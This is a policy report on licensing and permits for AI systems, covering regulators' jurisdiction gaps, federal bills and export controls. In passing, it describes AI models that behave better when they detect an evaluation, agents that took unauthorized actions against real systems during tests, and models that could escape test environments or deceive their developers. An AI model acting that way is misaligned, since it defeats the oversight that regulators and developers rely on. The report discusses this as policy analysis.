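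Later proposals have been more modest. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill on audits and transparency for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had left committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

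In early December, the FRONTIER Act was one of three major proposals on advanced AI in Congress, and none had become law. The news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none of them would override stronger state laws. In their current form, they should therefore not affect permit conditions.

That could change during negotiations. Companies that accept federal oversight will probably ask for relief from state rules in return, and a short clause that overrides state "AI laws" could cover much more than Congress intends. If Congress wants a single national rule for how companies develop advanced models, it should say explicitly that states may still license drivers, doctors and insurers that use AI, and attach conditions to those licenses.

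## Which AI systems and risks do permits fail to reach?

Most of the AI that people use needs no permit. A company can release a general chatbot to the public without any agency's approval, because no older law forbids software from answering questions. The same is largely true of personal agents, which act through their users' email, calendar and payment accounts. When an agent pays an electricity bill, the bank that moves the money has a charter and the utility has approved rates, but the agent's maker usually holds no license.

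Downloadable models are harder still to govern this way. Once a developer has published a model, anyone with a powerful enough computer can run a copy, so there is no single operator whose permit an agency could suspend. A robotaxi company that used such a model would still need its DMV permit, but a person running one at home needs no permit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use. Fifteen already rely on commercial technology, but the ratings assume that a major provider runs the model. Someone who retrains a downloaded copy can remove its built-in safeguards.

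When a developer uses a model only inside its own company, there are no passengers, patients or customers to protect, so the usual reasons for requiring a permit don't apply. The model can still do consequential work, such as writing and testing the code for the next model. Developers can usually keep private how much of this work is done without human review. Representative Whitesides's office has proposed a bill that would let federal evaluators ask them for that figure.

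### Where each regulator's power stops

Suppose a person who takes a blood thinner asks a general chatbot whether to stop taking it before having a tooth pulled. The chatbot recommends stopping for ten days, and on the sixth day the person has a stroke. The advice is bad for most patients, because the danger of a clot outweighs that of extra bleeding.

| Public body | What would give it power | What happened here |
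|---|---|---|
| State medical board | A licensed doctor used the chatbot | The patient asked it directly |
| Food and Drug Administration | The maker intended the software to diagnose or treat | The maker says it is a general assistant |
| State insurance department | An insurer used the chatbot to decide a claim | No insurer was involved |
| Utah's AI office | The company needed a waiver to issue a prescription | The chatbot gave only advice |
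| Zoning board or utility commission | The building or its power supply broke the terms | Both complied |
| State attorney general | The company misled its customers | A possible case, but only after the stroke |

The FDA has the strongest claim to jurisdiction of the permitting bodies. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and a company that advertises its chatbot with stories about diagnoses would find it hard to deny a medical purpose. The agency has not yet tested this argument, as with Doctronic.

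Since January 2026, California's health licensing boards have been able to act against a company whose AI implies that it is a licensed professional. A chatbot can avoid this by never calling itself a doctor, but its advice about a blood thinner could be just as bad. Illinois's therapy law also covers unlicensed companies, but it is much harder to enforce against a general assistant that never advertises therapy than against a service that does.

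### One model under many regulators

These gaps exist because a permit has to attach to something an agency can identify, such as a stretch of road, a profession or an insurance company. A general-purpose model is used in all of these areas at once, and its developer may not hold a license in any of them.

Schwab and colleagues argue that every product built on a model inherits the capabilities the model gained in training, and that no single application shows all the resulting risks. Suppose a model tends to agree too readily with its users. A medical board might see one doctor whose mistaken diagnosis the model confirmed, while an insurance examiner might find claim summaries that lean toward what the adjuster expected. Each would treat the problem as local, and neither could order the developer to retrain the model.

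Their survey of 20 jurisdictions suggests that general AI rules have so far done little to fill the gap. About four in five of the governing bodies they mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Prohibitions addressed uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' capabilities. Outside the European Union, they found no binding requirement for developers to have their models evaluated.

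Permits for particular uses are worth keeping because the same model can be harmless when it drafts a party invitation and dangerous when it doses a patient. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) points out that legal harm occurs where someone uses a system, and that missing logs or a missing off switch are not properties of the model. This is a reasonable argument for regulating uses rather than the model itself. But use permits don't help much with a fault that appears in 50 uses, or with harm that occurs before anyone outside the company has used the model.

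### Staff and evidence

Permits can also fail in the sectors they cover. Aircraft certification is often cited as the standard for AI, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX because the regulator depended too heavily on the applicant. The Federal Aviation Administration had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing misled the agency about the conditions in which a new flight-control program could activate, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

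Agencies that license AI have less experience and often less money. The American nuclear regulator bills applicants by the hour, at a standard rate of a little over $300 in the mid-2020s. At that rate, the DMV's $3,275 application fee would pay for about ten hours of review. The best reply to complaints about scarce staff is that agencies can charge for the review they need, since a company that has spent billions of dollars on robotaxis could afford a few thousand hours.

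More staff would not solve the problem if they only read what the company sent them. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognized the test and turned on the full pollution controls. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on ordinary roads and found some cars far above the legal limit. Regulators would have much the same difficulty with an AI model that behaves better when it detects an evaluation.

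The Volkswagen case is also the best defense of permits. The company explained away the road results for more than a year. It admitted the cheating only after California and the federal government made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Like the Cruise case, it suggests that an agency needs independent evidence. It also suggests that threatening to withhold the next permit is a good way to make a company explain that evidence.

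### Companies that move and rules that spread

In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them with a promise of "wide open roads". Fifteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The governor then suspended Uber's testing in the state.

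A California permit might not have made the safety driver watch the road. But Arizona had advertised its light regulation to attract companies, which made it awkward for the state to supervise this one closely. Utah's Department of Commerce is in a similar position with the AI companies it has recruited to its regulatory sandbox.

Legislatures also face this kind of pressure, so the problem isn't unique to permits. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Publication helped in that case because safety advocates could read the text and attack it.

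Sometimes a strict state changes what companies do everywhere. California has regulated car exhaust since the 1960s, more than a dozen states adopted its limits, and carmakers often found it cheaper to build one cleaner design than two. Waymo may be a recent example, since it stopped driverless freeway rides nationally after California's order. Illinois had a narrower effect on Ash Therapy, which blocked users there but kept operating in other states.

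The difference is probably how easily a company can separate its markets. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views on this. One is that AI rules spread less readily than European privacy rules did, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for the strict market. The other is that Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each market costs too much.

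Both views could be right about different permit conditions. If a state requires a report, the company can write one for that state. If it requires the model to refuse to help with a certain kind of attack, the company will be tempted to train that refusal once and use it everywhere. But the company can also add a separate filter for that state's users, which is cheap and doesn't affect users elsewhere.

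### Permits that protect the companies already there

The objection that licensing creates a barrier to entry is better supported than most objections to licensing. A 2015 Obama White House review of research on occupational licensing found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but improved quality in only two of 12. That is a poor record for a policy that governments justify as protection, though it may understate the benefits of licensing in surgery or aviation, because many of the occupations reviewed carry little risk of death.

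AI permits could also easily favor established companies over new ones. Waymo could have paid the $6 million in Washington, D.C.'s failed bill, but a new company with better software might not have been able to. California's requirement of a million test miles for driverless trucks has a similar effect, though the testing at least produces some evidence about the truck.

Agencies can reduce this problem by scaling requirements with the number of people exposed. A company with five vehicles on one route could start with a small bond and close supervision, then provide more evidence as it expanded. This works less well for general models, because a small company can publish one that millions of people download within a week.

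### Risks that come before any permit

A permit for a robotaxi or a prescribing system applies when the product is about to be released to the public, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents that had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. The tests were meant to explore what the agents could do, so these figures don't show how often such events happen in ordinary use. No customer was involved, and an agency that waits for an application to deploy would have learned of the events only if the testers chose to publish them.

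In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully open about loss of control over unreleased models. They asked for mandatory, independent evaluations before a company deploys a model internally as well as before it releases one. Testing before internal deployment makes sense because a model that can break out of a test environment can do so whether or not the company plans to sell it.

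A model's ability to help with weapons also begins with its training. If a chatbot can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, its owner's local permits don't affect what a user does with the answer. Older permits still matter when the user needs physical materials. American laboratories must register before possessing certain dangerous pathogens, and explosives require licenses. These controls can stop someone who already has the instructions, but they offer little protection against a weapon made from ordinary supplies or a cyberattack that needs only a computer.

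Several states have passed or considered laws aimed at the developers themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus around requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, including in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Outsiders can see what a company has promised in its published framework, but unlike a permit applicant, the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to approve those promises.

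### An older license that reached frontier models

One existing permit system, export licensing, did reach the most advanced models in 2026. American law has long required licenses to send some technologies abroad, and on June 12 the Commerce Department applied these controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, after the company announced that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. The order forced both models out of public use, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

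OpenAI was more cautious two weeks later. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. It released the model more widely after the administration approved the launch in July. Yet the president's June 2 executive order had stated that nothing in the relevant section authorized mandatory licensing, and the government still called its review voluntary.

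The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to how this administration did so. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in August and did not publish it. A president could therefore delay one company's model and approve a competitor's without having to give a reason, or let one political party use a new model before the other.

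Five Democratic senators complained that month about unpredictable oversight and "opaque standards", according to Senator Warner's office (2026). A letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) asks which legal powers the administration intends to use, and whether it will use export controls to bar foreign nationals in the United States from using a model. These basic questions were still open two months after the government took two products off the market.

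The episode shows that an agency can sometimes extend an old license very quickly to cover a general model. But export law is meant to control what foreigners obtain. It is badly suited to a model that deceives its own developer, and it is irrelevant to advice given to an American patient about blood thinners.

### Licensing high-risk AI

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) proposes a general license for high-risk AI. A high-risk system would be unlawful until its provider had shown a public authority that it was secure, accurate, appropriate for its purpose, free of discrimination and open to correction. The provider would have to do this before selling the system, and the public could see the justification or a summary of it.

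Regulators who act late can harm users, as when Italy blocked Replika, an AI companion, in 2023. Some users had become attached to it and were distressed when it changed or disappeared. The regulator had to either leave an unlawful product in use or hurt the people who depended on it. Requiring a license in advance would have avoided this choice, at least for users who had not yet become attached.

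The plan would need a statute that forbids unlicensed systems and an authority with the power to refuse them. Europe's AI Act partly does this by requiring an assessment before sale, but for most high-risk uses the provider can do the assessment itself. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard may not seem workable now, when companies of every size use AI. They suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps once a system affects more than a million people.

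That threshold would spare small companies, but it would let a system reach a million people before anyone has to justify it. The paper also defines its scope by the European list of high-risk uses, even though it criticizes that list as too rigid. A general chatbot that gives medical advice could fall outside the list unless a regulator first classified it as a medical device, a decision the FDA has avoided.

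They also hope license fees would pay for better regulators. Fees already fund around two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs and have helped it hire reviewers and work faster. Critics worry that an agency paid by applicants comes to see them as clients. A legislature could limit this risk by setting the fee in law and making it the same whether the agency approves or refuses the application.

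### A certificate that a computer can read

Saparning proposes a more automatic version. An AI system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and how easily an auditor can trace its actions. Each country would set minimum scores for each use. A system that met all of them would get a digital certificate, possibly with conditions such as a human veto. A hospital's computers could then check that the certificate was still valid before running the system.

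A high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. Suppose a hospital's AI system scores 90, 85, 88, 60 and 92, and the minimum for each area is 70. Its average is 83, but it would be refused because it scored only 60 for human control. In safety-critical uses, the bottom of the estimated range must also meet the minimum, so a control score of 75, give or take eight, would fail because it could be as low as 67.

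This is a sensible rule for safety, and a certificate that expires or becomes invalid after an incident would suit software that changes often. But the proposal defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, and then approves systems whose scores are high enough. Taken literally, the rule would reject a system for being too safe. Saparning presumably means a high score to indicate low risk, and a human official would guess that. The mistake is more serious in machine-readable law than in an essay because a computer would apply the rule as written.

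A deeper problem is that the evidence behind the scores may be false. Saparning expects companies to game the tests and forge documents, so the system would give each document a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. This would detect later tampering but not show whether the document was true in the first place, so Volkswagen's rigged test results would have passed the check.

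Insurers could start requiring such certificates without a new law, and under the proposal they would do so in 2026 and 2027. Making the certificate a legal permit would require a statute that forbids uncertified use, names who may issue certificates and lets rejected companies appeal. Saparning expects that stage between 2027 and 2029.

Another objection is that certification could reduce competition, and Saparning provides evidence for this. It lists "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" among the strategic advantages for whoever controls the certificate, and cites Boeing's control of certification work with the FAA as a precedent. After the 737 MAX crashes, a legislature should treat that comparison as a warning. It could require that several bodies be able to issue certificates, under a public standard that none of them owns.

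### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the bill would create a full licensing system for the most advanced models and require approval before release. In effect, it would give a legal basis to what the administration has been doing informally. Congress would have to create the regulator, give it the power to refuse approval, and pay for its staff. Like other unfinished bills, the Act will lapse in January unless it passes first.

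If approval is required only before release, a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months without applying. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It could also require minimum levels of human oversight, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Under the Ban Superintelligence Act, a company would need a federal permit just to work on "advanced" AI, and the head of a new department could define and redefine that term, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. This approach would best cover the risks that arise before release, but it would also give one official the most power.

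A legislature also has to decide which models need approval. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. A fixed threshold spares small developers, but it may miss capable models. Ansari notes that a model can make up for less training by doing more computing when it answers, and suggests that an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations of training might then need only 10²⁴, a hundredth of the threshold.

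The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would have independent organizations check the models, whereas SAFE relies on government staff. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (September 2026) praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. Private checkers can pay salaries that attract people who understand the models. But if developers choose and pay the checkers, a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* considers a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an obvious choice to decide whether a model is safe to release.

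A government gatekeeper again raises the worry about favoritism, and the appointment process could make it worse. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that an earlier text of the bill let the Commerce Secretary appoint the official in charge without Senate confirmation. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to come with public disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Companies may also raise the unsettled free-speech objection to government approval before publication, particularly for downloadable models.

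Even a well-designed approval depends on having enough people to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a different plan for mandatory testing by CAISI. Under that plan, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Britain's six-week default for driverless shuttles is similar. The worst likely result for shuttles is a badly placed bus stop or some blocked traffic, which the agency can correct by changing the permit. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, so if the agency misses its deadline for a downloadable model, the company should have to wait. To keep the agency from using that rule to delay indefinitely, the statute could require it to publish its reasons for each extension and allow the developer to challenge them in court.
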